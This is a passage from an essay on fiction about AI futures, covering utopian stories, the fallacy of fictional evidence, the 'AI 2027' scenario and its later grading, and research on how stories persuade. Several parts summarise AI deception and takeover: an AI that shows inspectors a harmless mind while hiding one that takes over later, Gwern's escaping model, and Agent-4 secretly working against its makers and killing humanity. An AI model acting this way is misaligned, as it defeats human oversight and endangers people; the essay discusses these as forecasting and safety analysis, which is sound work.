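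The low scores can't come from a lack of conflict in the storytelling, because these were short descriptions with no plot. Karnofsky thinks utopias score badly because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. His example is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. Each sentence of the summary describes an improvement, but he still pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. His impression worsened when he learned that the community raises children together and has a taboo on saying thank you.

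A writer can leave out the details and promise only freedom, but then readers have nothing to picture. Karnofsky concludes that the problem is describing utopia, and that the idea itself may be sound.

The survey supports him only in part. If utopias fail because each one suits a single kind of person, the ratings for each should be split. An average doesn't show whether they are, because a world that half the participants rate 5 and the other half rate 2 averages 3.5, and so does a world that everybody finds fairly nice.

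The winning description also states that everyone in that world feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Some of the people who gave it a lukewarm 3 may not have believed the description. Others may have wanted something besides fulfilment, perhaps without being able to say what.

### Danger on request

Armstrong wrote "Just Another Day in Utopia" for his friends at Christmas in 2011. Ishtar goes to sleep beside her lover Ted and wakes up locked in a safe, on a triplane that is about to crash into the temple of Solomon. She escapes on a severed wing. Her enemy, Nero the 2nd, has kidnapped Ted and wants a Stradivarius violin as ransom. She then crashes into an oak tree shaped like a duck.

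Ishtar has asked for all of this. Powerful AIs called the Machines run her world, and they let people choose how much excitement, pain and danger they want. She has allowed herself moderate pain, and the Machines won't let the fall kill her. When she says "pause", the adventure stops so that she can talk to the man whose tree she has damaged. He has spent two centuries trimming a landscape by hand, and he plans to paint it when it is perfect. He has refused all protection from the Machines and has already lost his work twice.

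Ishtar's friend Sigsimund helps people through jealousy and broken relationships, which most humans have decided to keep. The Machines have agreed to leave discoveries in physics to humans. Ishtar once spent two decades as a housewife and became very good at making biscuits. The story shows several ways to fill a day besides adventures, which only 32% of people make a major part of their lives.

Letting people choose their own danger is a clever way to create conflict, but it works less well when one person's danger falls on somebody else. One reader was uncomfortable that Nero might permanently destroy the Stradivarius, depriving everyone of the violin so that Ishtar's day could have real stakes. Another thought that people are bad at judging what they want and might make choices that leave them miserable. A third called the story's whole world a wasteful dystopia because the same resources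 could support vastly more people living productive lives.

Armstrong said in the discussion that he had found it harder to write a utopia that wasn't scary. Fear is entertaining, and it seemed too easy to him to tell readers that a frightening thing is secretly good. That is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's method for writing stories, but it doesn't address his prediction about real futures.

He meant a later story to be harder still, with no hidden flaw in its utopia and no outside enemy. *The Challenge of Writing Utopia* lists what he had to decide, including whether the AIs should make ten trillion copies of a person who wants them, given that they can, what happens when someone wants to join a group that doesn't want him, and what to do about people who enjoy being nasty. A novelist can't leave these questions to the characters' good sense, because some people in a real utopia would be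 internet trolls.

### One small step after another

Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* (2025) starts with a man who is much more like its readers. He writes code, plays a space game on his commute and has few friends. He turns on the AI assistant in his glasses because it is convenient. When he says that many people are just killing time until they die, the assistant tells him that his future self will live in virtual worlds and look back on him with love.

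Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, then changes him a little at a time. The man learns to read the assistant's messages as shapes and colours, which makes him quicker in conversation. He starts using a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection. A brain scanner shows him the shame and anger behind his habits. He joins a book club, meets Elena, goes dancing and marries her. They leave their bodies and later merge into a single mind, which Ngo calls "ze". Ze brings up three children, who learn physics by launching rockets through simulated solar systems. Eventually ze joins a hivemind, a large group that thinks as one.

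In 2009 a commenter under *Eutopia is Scary* predicted that the most shocking thing about the future would be the end of individuals. Many readers of Ngo's story would refuse a hivemind if it were offered on the first page. By the last page it seems almost cosy, because each step towards it solves a problem the man had at the time. This suggests that some of the resistance to good futures comes from unfamiliarity. The story also has plenty of conflict, which takes place inside the man's head.

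But small steps can also make a bad outcome seem natural. The assistant predicts that he will be glad, and AI systems then spend years advising him in his own voice. Early on, he worries about subliminal messages but tries the technology.

The ending gives him a way to check. When the hivemind can't agree whether to colonise the stars, it splits up so that each member can decide alone. He wonders how he ever bore the loneliness and immediately decides to join the voyage, although each colony will be almost a single organism made of a billion minds. He is better placed to choose than Stephen Grass because he can compare life alone with life in the group. But a few minutes alone after decades in the group is a poor test of living alone, and a man deprived of a drug might decide just as quickly to go back to it.

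One reader of Ngo's story asked how the man keeps a job talking to customers when the AIs understand people so well, where the AIs have gone by the end, and what laws or alignment methods produced such a world. The story leaves these questions open, and it doesn't need to answer them, because it is about whether a person could love what he becomes.

### The space heater's inheritance

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a long philosophical book presented as a lecture series, with stories in between. According to *David Udell's Shortform*, its premise is that machines will be better than people at leisure as well as work. Nobody would need to study, because a benevolent machine could put the knowledge straight into their head.

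In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Nick Bostrom's suggestions for people who feel that each easier pleasure is a kind of cheating.

| What someone insists on | What Bostrom suggests |
|---|---|
| Feeling good | Safe, refined bliss produced directly in the brain |
| Enjoying something outside their own head | Art and science, with a mind improved to appreciate them |
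| Pleasures that don't run out | Tea, walks and comfortable routines |
| A chance of failing | Games, or climbing Everest without help |
| Making a difference to someone | Climbing Everest for a person who has promised to be sad otherwise |
| Making a difference that nobody arranged | Religious ritual, or honouring a dead grandmother's wishes |

Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly what a weightlifter would lift next year. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, which is to have zones without the helpful machines, where climbers can really die. Even then, it is hard to decide what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse and shouts that he has changed his mind.

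In the fable of ThermoRex, the world's richest man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his cheap space heater, which he says improved his life when the people around him were backbiting and ungracious. The trustees try to work out how to help a heater, which wants nothing. They connect it to an AI and gradually give it a mind. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* reports that the heater learns to speak, becomes an international celebrity, and by the end is superintelligent and perhaps divine.

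A character then asks what the trustees should have done if the heater, when it first began to have a mind, had asked them to disconnect the AI. Agreeing would have destroyed the only creature they could benefit, and refusing would have overruled its first wish. Conitzer's ants raise a similar difficulty, but the heater is a purer case because it had no wishes before the trustees started, so what would be good for it depends on what they turn it into. A person whom a machine could improve without limit might be in much the same position.

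The blogger Scott Alexander's main complaint about Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is that none of its stories seems to take place in the utopia. He considers this an important failure because a story would test whether the parts of such a world fit together. After finishing the book, he wasn't sure he could write such a story himself. He also found Bostrom fairly cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia. Bostrom seems aware that he is holding back, since in the last lecture a college dean stops him before he can reveal the meaning of life.

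### A contest for good futures

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, offered $100,000 in prizes for hopeful accounts of the year 2045. Entrants had to assume that artificial general intelligence had existed for several years without ruining the world. They wrote short stories about daily life and a timeline from the present to 2045, so each needed some account of how people had solved alignment.

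One finalist imagined that researchers would learn to read an AI's beliefs directly. They could then find out what it expected to happen if they gave it free access to the internet, and whether it expected people to still be alive in a hundred years. If the AI expected a catastrophe, governments would have a reason to stop racing and work together.

He later published a long appendix about what he had left out. Fiction had given him little room for technical details, and he had thought it irresponsible to discuss some of the worst risks in a piece for the general public. The biggest gap was that an AI might expect the inspection and could build a harmless mind for the researchers to read while hiding a smaller one that would take over later. He had noticed this problem while writing, set it aside to finish the entry, and still didn't know how to solve it.

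He also admitted that he laughed whenever he reread one of his plot points, in which delegates from around the world agree on how to combine everybody's preferences after a week of relaxed discussion. He wrote it that way because he was afraid that predicting endless quarrelling might help cause it.

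## Whether a story can be evidence about AI

The contest finalist feared that a story might help bring about what it predicted. Readers can also make the simpler mistake of treating invented events as though they had really happened. Yudkowsky described this mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461.

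### Treating films as history

Yudkowsky wrote that when he mentioned advanced AI, people brought up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They knew these were fiction, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when he asked them to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened on a planet much like Earth.

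Screenwriters choose wars that make good films, whereas a real war happened whether or not it suits the person citing it. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, though this may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots. A commenter under *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), a LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky's essay, noticed a similar distortion in *Terminator 2*. The commenter argued that the killer robot would really have won as soon as it had a clear view of the boy it was hunting, and that the machines could have sent a nuclear bomb instead.

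Even if readers corrected for storytellers' preference for heroes, a storyteller would still have to pick one course of events. A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 45%, and admit to knowing nothing about the rest. Yudkowsky parodies a novelist who tries this, with a hero who creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

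People who begin with a film also skip most of the work of forecasting. Yudkowsky measures this work in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. To simplify, suppose the future in *The Matrix* is one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely futures. It would take 98 bits of evidence to reduce them to four, and only two more to pick out the right one. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* acts as if they already had the first 98 bits.

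Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing from fiction. Somebody had suggested that brain implants wouldn't make people much more intelligent, and cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has the most advanced implants but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional person. But Vinge did choose to write him that way, which is weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

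Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful AI will turn on its makers, and she reads a novel in which it does. If somebody was equally likely to write that novel whether or not the danger is real, she should stay at 20%. But suppose the novelist is an expert who would write it with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it isn't. Her estimate should then rise to

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23%.

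She would learn more by asking the expert.

Yudkowsky went on to write many of the best-known stories on this subject, and he explained why in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009). He thought some things can't be conveyed as a list of statements. In one of his scenes, a teacher asks a student a rapid series of questions, and the student answers each time that he would need less than a second. Asked how long he takes to change his mind about a cherished theory, the student gives the same answer out of habit, and the teacher shouts at him for completing the pattern. A reader who has fallen into the same rhythm learns what the mistake feels like.

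He was comfortable using fiction for short philosophical points but had doubts about longer stories set in the future. He wrote that warning people about fictional evidence doesn't stop them from generalising from it, and that no story can be a rational projection because it has to be specific.

### Possible, exceptional and likely

People use stories about AI to argue that something is possible, that a general rule has an exception, or that something is likely. Fiction can show the first two by itself, but it can't show that anything is likely.

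The philosopher David Lewis thought fiction could establish what is possible. In a 1983 postscript to his paper "Truth in Fiction", he imagined someone who doubts that a beggar could be dignified. A story about a dignified beggar might prove the doubter wrong, provided the author works it out more fully than philosophers usually do with their examples. "With Folded Hands" works out such a story about a machine that guards people from harm, as its makers intended, and makes them miserable. A reader who thought such a machine was impossible has to find a flaw in the plot or accept that one could exist.

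A story can read smoothly and still be about something impossible. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen doubted that people can tell whether far-fetched things are possible just by imagining them. Anyone can picture a moon made of cheese without knowing whether it could hold together. Readers follow the parable of the Outcome Pump easily, though nobody knows whether a device could reset time. The parable's lesson doesn't depend on the answer, because it is about the wording of the wish.

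A story can also supply an exception to a rule. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used two very short stories to argue against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one, Smith has good reason to think that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but few people would say that he knew it. An invented case was enough because the definition was supposed to fit every case anyone could describe.

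A fictional counterexample can't refute a rule about what usually happens, so a story about a robot that ruins a household doesn't refute the claim that well-tested robots are usually safe. A counterexample to a moral rule also depends on the reader's moral judgment. Sledge is cheerful after the humanoids' operation, and he is an exception to the rule that satisfied people are well off only for readers who think he is badly off, which a hedonist would deny.

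A plot cannot show that an event is likely, because an author can write about a machine that betrays its makers as easily as about one that serves them faithfully. To judge how likely the event is, readers need evidence from outside the story, such as how often similarly trained systems misbehave in tests.

Philosophers disagree about how much an imagined case adds to an argument. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, holds that a thought experiment is an argument with picturesque details, and is only as reliable as the argument. On his view, a reader could reduce "Runaround" to its premises about rules and weights and ignore the setting on Mercury. Tamar Gendler disagrees, and her main example comes from Galileo. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down. But the two together weigh more, so they should fall faster. Gendler argues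 that picturing the stones led people to reorganise what they already half knew about falling bodies, and that the bare premises would not have convinced them in the same way.

Noël Carroll argued in "The Wheel of Virtue" (2002) that novels can work as thought experiments by making readers compare characters who have more or less of some virtue. Gregory Currie is more sceptical, and in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) he questioned whether there was much evidence that fiction improves moral thinking.

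*Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* takes a position between these, that fiction provides little evidence but can provide insight, often in the form of a hypothesis that a reader had never considered and should not ignore. Because people, unlike a perfect reasoner, haven't already considered every hypothesis, a story can improve their forecasts without being evidence for anything. An insight can also mislead. One commenter thought *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had given him an amazingly useful perspective, but later decided that it had made him paranoid. Another said that in a sane world, people would get ideas about the future from serious analysis and wouldn't have to rely on storytellers for them.

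### What detail does to belief

Suppose that the disaster in a story needs ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35,

or about 35%. A reader who finds every step believable may well put the book down thinking that the disaster is more likely than not.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that adding detail to an event can make it seem more likely, even though the added detail can only make the event less likely. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, presumably because the invasion supplied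 a reason for the break. But the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, because the break happens whenever both do.

The figure of 35% is often too low for a real story, because the steps are seldom independent. A company that ignores one warning will probably ignore the next. An ending can also be likely even when each route to it is unlikely. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads there is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one story shows that this story probably won't happen, but may show very little about how likely its ending is.

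Detail can also expose a weak argument. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, Yudkowsky points out that it is much easier to say that slavery is good for the slave than to write a believable story in which it is. When a story shows a particular person living as a slave, readers notice what the general statement left out. The contest finalist likewise noticed the gap in his plan for reading an AI's beliefs when he wrote the plot.

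This works best when readers already know how the things in the story behave. They have watched people all their lives, so they can tell when a contented slave is unconvincing. Few of them know how a neural network behaves, so a novelist could give one absurd abilities without most readers noticing. The finalist caught his own mistake because he understood the technology and looked for problems.

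### Gwern's takeover story

In "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022), a story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, a routine experiment at a technology company produces a model that escapes onto the internet, copies itself and destroys humanity. Gwern linked many of the steps to real research, so a sceptical reader can check whether a given technique exists. The links make those steps harder to dismiss as impossible, but they don't show how likely the steps are to follow one another. Gwern also didn't give the steps dates that anyone could check later.

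### AI 2027

"AI 2027", published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, gives dates for the events it describes. Kokotajlo had published another scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who didn't notice the 2021 date could mistake that scenario for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the previous four years. That is a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo, though people tend to remember the old forecasts that came true.

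The group wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They based it on existing trends, about 25 exercises in which people played governments and companies, and comments from more than a hundred readers. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending the first time. They then wrote a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome.

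In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has AI systems that program better than any human by March 2027, and it uses them to speed up its research. Later that year, its researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival close behind.

In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside experts, who train new systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and prospers, but a very small group controls the machines. "AI 2027" says it isn't recommending this course.

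### Criticisms of the forecast

Some of the disagreement came from inside the project. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had helped with the research on timing, thought the superhuman programmers would take about three times as long to develop as the other forecasters expected. Lifland's median for that step was 2030, three years later than in the story. Readers who take "AI 2027" as its authors' best guess about the date are therefore reading it too literally.

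A physicist who writes as titotal criticised the mathematics behind the date. The forecast relied on the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. One version of its growth curve made each doubling of that length take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, for instance, then infinitely many doublings fit into

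5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The curve goes to infinity in just over four years, even if today's AI can only do tasks that take a person one second. So the conclusion came mostly from the assumption about the curve, and very little from measurements of real systems. The authors later built a new model.

They also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up work at AI companies. They published before METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, released a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, later said that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high.

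### The authors' own grades

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Prediction | In "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
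| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The graders got 65% by averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, and the authors thought this gave that category too much weight. The length of programming tasks was growing at 104% of the speed in their original model but only 66% of the speed in their published graph, because the graph contained an error.

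In *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, an outside reader noted that a model had scored 82% on the bug-fixing test by late September, and called this remarkably close to the predicted 85%. The authors were less generous and called progress on the same test surprisingly slow. The best score had been 72% when they made the prediction, and by their count it had risen 2.5 points out of an expected 13.

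In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They put the speed of AI progress at 70–90% of the story's, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. They had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power, so the rise from 65% doesn't mean that AI progress sped up. They thought the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They called the mid-2026 section "more of a miss", because there was no sign that China's government had merged its AI projects as the story predicted.

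These grades are a real test of the scenario's early steps, because revenue could have stalled and AI agents could have proved useless for programming. The authors deserve credit for publishing numbers that could turn out wrong, which Gwern and most novelists didn't do. But several of the successful predictions were easy. The scenario's account of how companies train their models was already true when the scenario was published, as the authors acknowledge.

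Many of the early predictions would also have come true in futures with no Agent-4. Someone who expects AI to become an ordinary and very profitable technology would predict high revenue too. A better test would use predictions on which that person and Kokotajlo disagree. The grading also gives little basis for comparing the scenario with other forecasts. People who answered a forecasting survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on the bug-fixing test by the end of the year. The actual score was 81%, so they overestimated progress much as the scenario's authors did.

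Predicting the speed of progress is also different from predicting what the machines will want. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* wrote that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes seriously wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* does check one prediction about behaviour, that 2025 would bring no unprompted incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. It lists xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as a possible exception, but leaves open whether the incident counts, because users had partly provoked it.

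Kokotajlo treats the story as a sequence of events that may happen faster or slower than written. If events roughly follow the sequence, he adjusts the dates, and if they diverge from it, he considers the scenario to have failed. That is a sensible way to update a forecast, but the authors haven't said how far events would have to diverge before the scenario counts as failed. Without such a limit, they could keep moving the dates of a wrong scenario for years.

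### The reader who felt manipulated

"Three Worlds Collide" makes no predictions that anyone could check. One anonymous reader noticed that they agreed with Yudkowsky more after finishing it, and wrote that this "seems to be a sign of manipulation and not of rationality." Robin Hanson, who wrote for Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, likewise said he would rather read academic philosophers because their style leaves less room for sneaky persuasion.

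Yudkowsky answered in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* that he had set out his arguments in essays before he published the story, and had made the Superhappies' case as attractive as he could. He also defended fiction as a form of moral argument. He thought *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was a valid argument against slavery because it made readers feel what slaves suffered, and human morality is partly built on such sympathy. He accepted that if slaves had felt nothing, the novel would have deceived everyone it moved.

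The force of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as an argument depends on facts outside the novel. Harriet Beecher Stowe seems to have understood this. When critics called her book a fabrication, she published *A Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1853), a volume of documents about real cases. Yudkowsky can't do the same for the Superhappies, the aliens in his story "Three Worlds Collide", because there are no real cases to document.

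A writer can also mislead by choosing whose experience to show. Members of Yudkowsky's old mailing list, SL4, debated whether it is worse to torture one person or to let an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Stuart Armstrong argued against the torture with a short story about the victim. Yudkowsky replied that the proper answer would be an equally enormous number of stories about dust specks. He tried to post a thousand lines reading "DUST SPECK", but the software stopped him.

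One commenter thought "Three Worlds Collide" was lopsided in this way. He wrote that the Superhappies' argument was presented fairly, but their ending was a single dull part in which everyone dreads the future, while the ending at Huygens got two parts and all the clever ideas. The complaint is reasonable, but if Yudkowsky was trying to manipulate his readers, he failed with at least one other commenter, who said the story had pushed him further towards the Superhappies.

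The anonymous reader was right to be suspicious but too quick to call the change manipulation, since people also agree more with an author who has given them a good argument. One way to tell whether an argument or manipulation changed the reader's mind is to write the argument down without the characters and see whether it still persuades. The reader could do this if they had come to agree that a mind can understand every human objection and still not care, but not if they had only come to admire the Confessor. In *AI Fables*, Bard, who dislikes propaganda, asked for stories that give people ideas to think with and let them draw their own conclusions.

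Yudkowsky would object that this test discards the experience, which was the reason for telling a story. Readers of stories about slavery could check the experience against the memoirs of people who had escaped, such as Frederick Douglass. But nobody has lived without pain or embarrassment among the Superhappies, so a reader who shudders at the prospect has only Yudkowsky's description of what it would be like.

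## What stories have done to readers and to the field

A reader can shudder at the Superhappies without coming to believe anything new about AI. Psychologists have measured how much stories change people's beliefs, but mostly with stories about crime, illness or prejudice.

### Absorption in a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a state in which attention, imagination and feeling all focus on the story's events. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may lose sight of facts that contradict the plot. Green and Brock measured transportation by asking readers how much they agreed with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it."

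In Green and Brock's first three experiments, students read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Students who were more absorbed in the story thought such attacks were more common. In one experiment, Green and Brock also asked readers to circle anything in the text that rang false. Highly absorbed readers circled about 4 passages on average, and the others circled more than 10.

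Some students read an account labelled as a newspaper report and others read it labelled as a short story, but the label made little difference to what they believed afterwards. In the first experiment, about a third couldn't correctly say which label they had seen. This makes Yudkowsky's complaint that people argue from *The Terminator* as if it had happened seem less exaggerated.

These results don't show that absorption changed anyone's beliefs, since something else might make people both absorbed and fearful. In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock therefore tried to control absorption directly. They used a story about a boy and his dog, starving on an ice floe, who can't bring themselves to kill each other. Some students read it normally, while others had to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old. Both groups, and a third that hadn't read the story, then answered questions about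 matters such as loyalty to friends. On a 7-point scale, where higher scores meant more agreement with the story, the normal readers averaged 4.86, those looking for hard words 4.65 and the non-readers 4.50.

The two groups of readers together scored a quarter of a point above the non-readers, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The role of absorption is less certain, because the word-hunters also remembered the story slightly less well, and the gap between the two groups of readers remained in only one of the two checks that Green and Brock made for this difference in memory.

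### How large the effects are

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combines 77 experimental comparisons involving more than 24,000 participants. The stories were films, television programmes, radio dramas and podcasts. In 63 of the comparisons, the comparison group received no message or an unrelated one. The table gives the effects from those 63 in standard deviations.

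| What the researchers measured | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| All outcomes, more than a day later | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
| All outcomes, laboratory experiments | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| All outcomes, field experiments | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |

An effect of 0.24 would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 59th percentile. A shift of that size is useful for a health campaign, but far too small to convert someone to a new view. The field experiments most closely resemble how people ordinarily encounter stories, and their average effect is small enough to be consistent with no effect.

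Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between stories and plain statements of the same point, with no clear advantage for stories. Xu (2022) pooled 50 studies that compared stories with statistics and found a difference in persuasiveness close to zero. If these findings are right, the main advantage of stories may be that more people are willing to finish them.

People also resist stories less and remember them better than expository text, according to Green and Appel's 2024 review, *Narrative Transportation*. But the review describes research in which stories made people examine arguments less closely. Less scrutiny helps weak arguments and may hurt strong ones, so anyone who thinks the case for worrying about AI is strong has some reason to state it plainly.

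Most of these experiments dealt with health or prejudice against particular groups, where viewers already have opinions and some experience. Few people have experience of an AI with its own goals, so a story about one might change their views more, or they might dismiss it as science fiction.

### Films and what the public fears

The best-known account of how stories shape opinion about AI is *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in December 2018 by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, with a research centre in Cambridge. It traces stories about intelligent machines back to the golden servants in Homer's *Iliad* and to Talos, a bronze giant who threw stones at ships approaching Crete. Medieval scholars were rumoured to own bronze heads that could answer any question. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot",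 the robots destroy their makers.

The report argues that English-language stories usually give AI a human body and make it either wonderful or terrible. An accompanying announcement, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the robot cat who helps a boy in a Japanese comic. The report's claims about the effects of such stories rest on four workshops with more than 150 experts. It is a good record of what informed people believed about those effects, but the workshops didn't test those beliefs.

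Two of the Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, had sorted stories about AI into four hopes, each of which can turn into a fear. The hope of ease, for instance, can become the fear of obsolescence, as it does for Underhill in "With Folded Hands". With Kate Coughlan of the BBC, they then asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK about all eight hopes and fears. Their paper, *Scary Robots*, counted people as concerned if they chose one of the three most worried points on a 10-point scale.

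| Hope | Concerned | Fear it can become | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: computers do our chores | 13% | Obsolescence: machines replace us in jobs and relationships | 51% |
| Immortality: AI medicine lets us live forever | 21% | Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 38% |
| Gratification: AI is the perfect friend | 30% | Alienation: we prefer AI to people | 51% |
| Dominance: AI gives us smarter weapons | 34% | Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 45% |

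More people were worried than excited about two of the hopes, the perfect friend and smarter weapons. Thirty per cent thought computers would probably become more powerful than people, and 16% thought it unlikely. When the researchers asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the answers mentioned robots.

These fears resemble film plots, but the survey doesn't show that they came from films. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, a number Cave and colleagues considered too small to support a conclusion. People may also have worried about their jobs because they had read the news.

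Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment with Americans, came closer to testing the influence of films. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of such films before asking their opinion mainly affected the answers of the keenest science-fiction fans. The first result may just mean that people who already dislike killer robots watch more of these films because they enjoy seeing the robots lose.

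A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch different films. It could use the questions from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which tested whether human-like wording in texts about AI affects readers' opinions. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs and safety testing. Asking them after *The Terminator* and after a film about a helpful robot would show whether either film changes what people think, at least in the short term.

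### The wrong danger

Many researchers complain that killer-robot films draw attention to the wrong danger. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) pointed out that real AI often has no body for a film to show, because it is spread through larger systems, such as those that help doctors detect breast cancer. Cave and colleagues worried that people who picture AI as a robot will think about robots with guns and overlook algorithmic bias, in which software treats some groups unfairly, for instance when sorting job applications.

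Their own survey gives this complaint only limited support. More people worried about machines replacing them than about machines becoming more powerful than them, so fear of powerful machines hadn't displaced everyday worries. But the survey had no question about bias, and people may well have thought about it less than they should.

People who worry about a takeover object to the films for a different reason. They think a viewer who has learned from the films to watch for malice may be reassured by a polite assistant. A Terminator has red eyes and hates people, but the machines in the humanoid and Outcome Pump stories do harm without hating anyone.

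Defenders of the films reply that they helped people imagine the danger, and there is some evidence for this from two US presidents. In June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like that could happen. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. In 2023, Bruce Reed, an aide to President Biden, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and had found plenty more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October.

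*WarGames* is the stronger example, because Reagan's question set off the inquiry. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, so the order would probably have gone ahead without the film. The plot of *WarGames* was far-fetched, but it prompted Reagan to ask a useful question, and he asked somebody who knew the answer. A film about a robot with a gun could do the same for a president with good advisers, though it may do less for a voter who has nobody to ask.

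### Readers who joined

Stories have also brought people into the field. The one most often credited with this is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a very long work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015. In it, Harry has learned science before he arrives at Hogwarts and tries to apply it to magic. Although the story isn't about AI, it pointed readers to LessWrong, where they found essays on the subject.

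In LessWrong's 2014 user survey, about a quarter of some 1,500 respondents said HPMOR had brought them to the site, more than any other source except links from other websites. The novel matters less in effective altruism as a whole. In surveys of that movement, LessWrong ranks well behind personal contacts and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, as the way people first heard of it.

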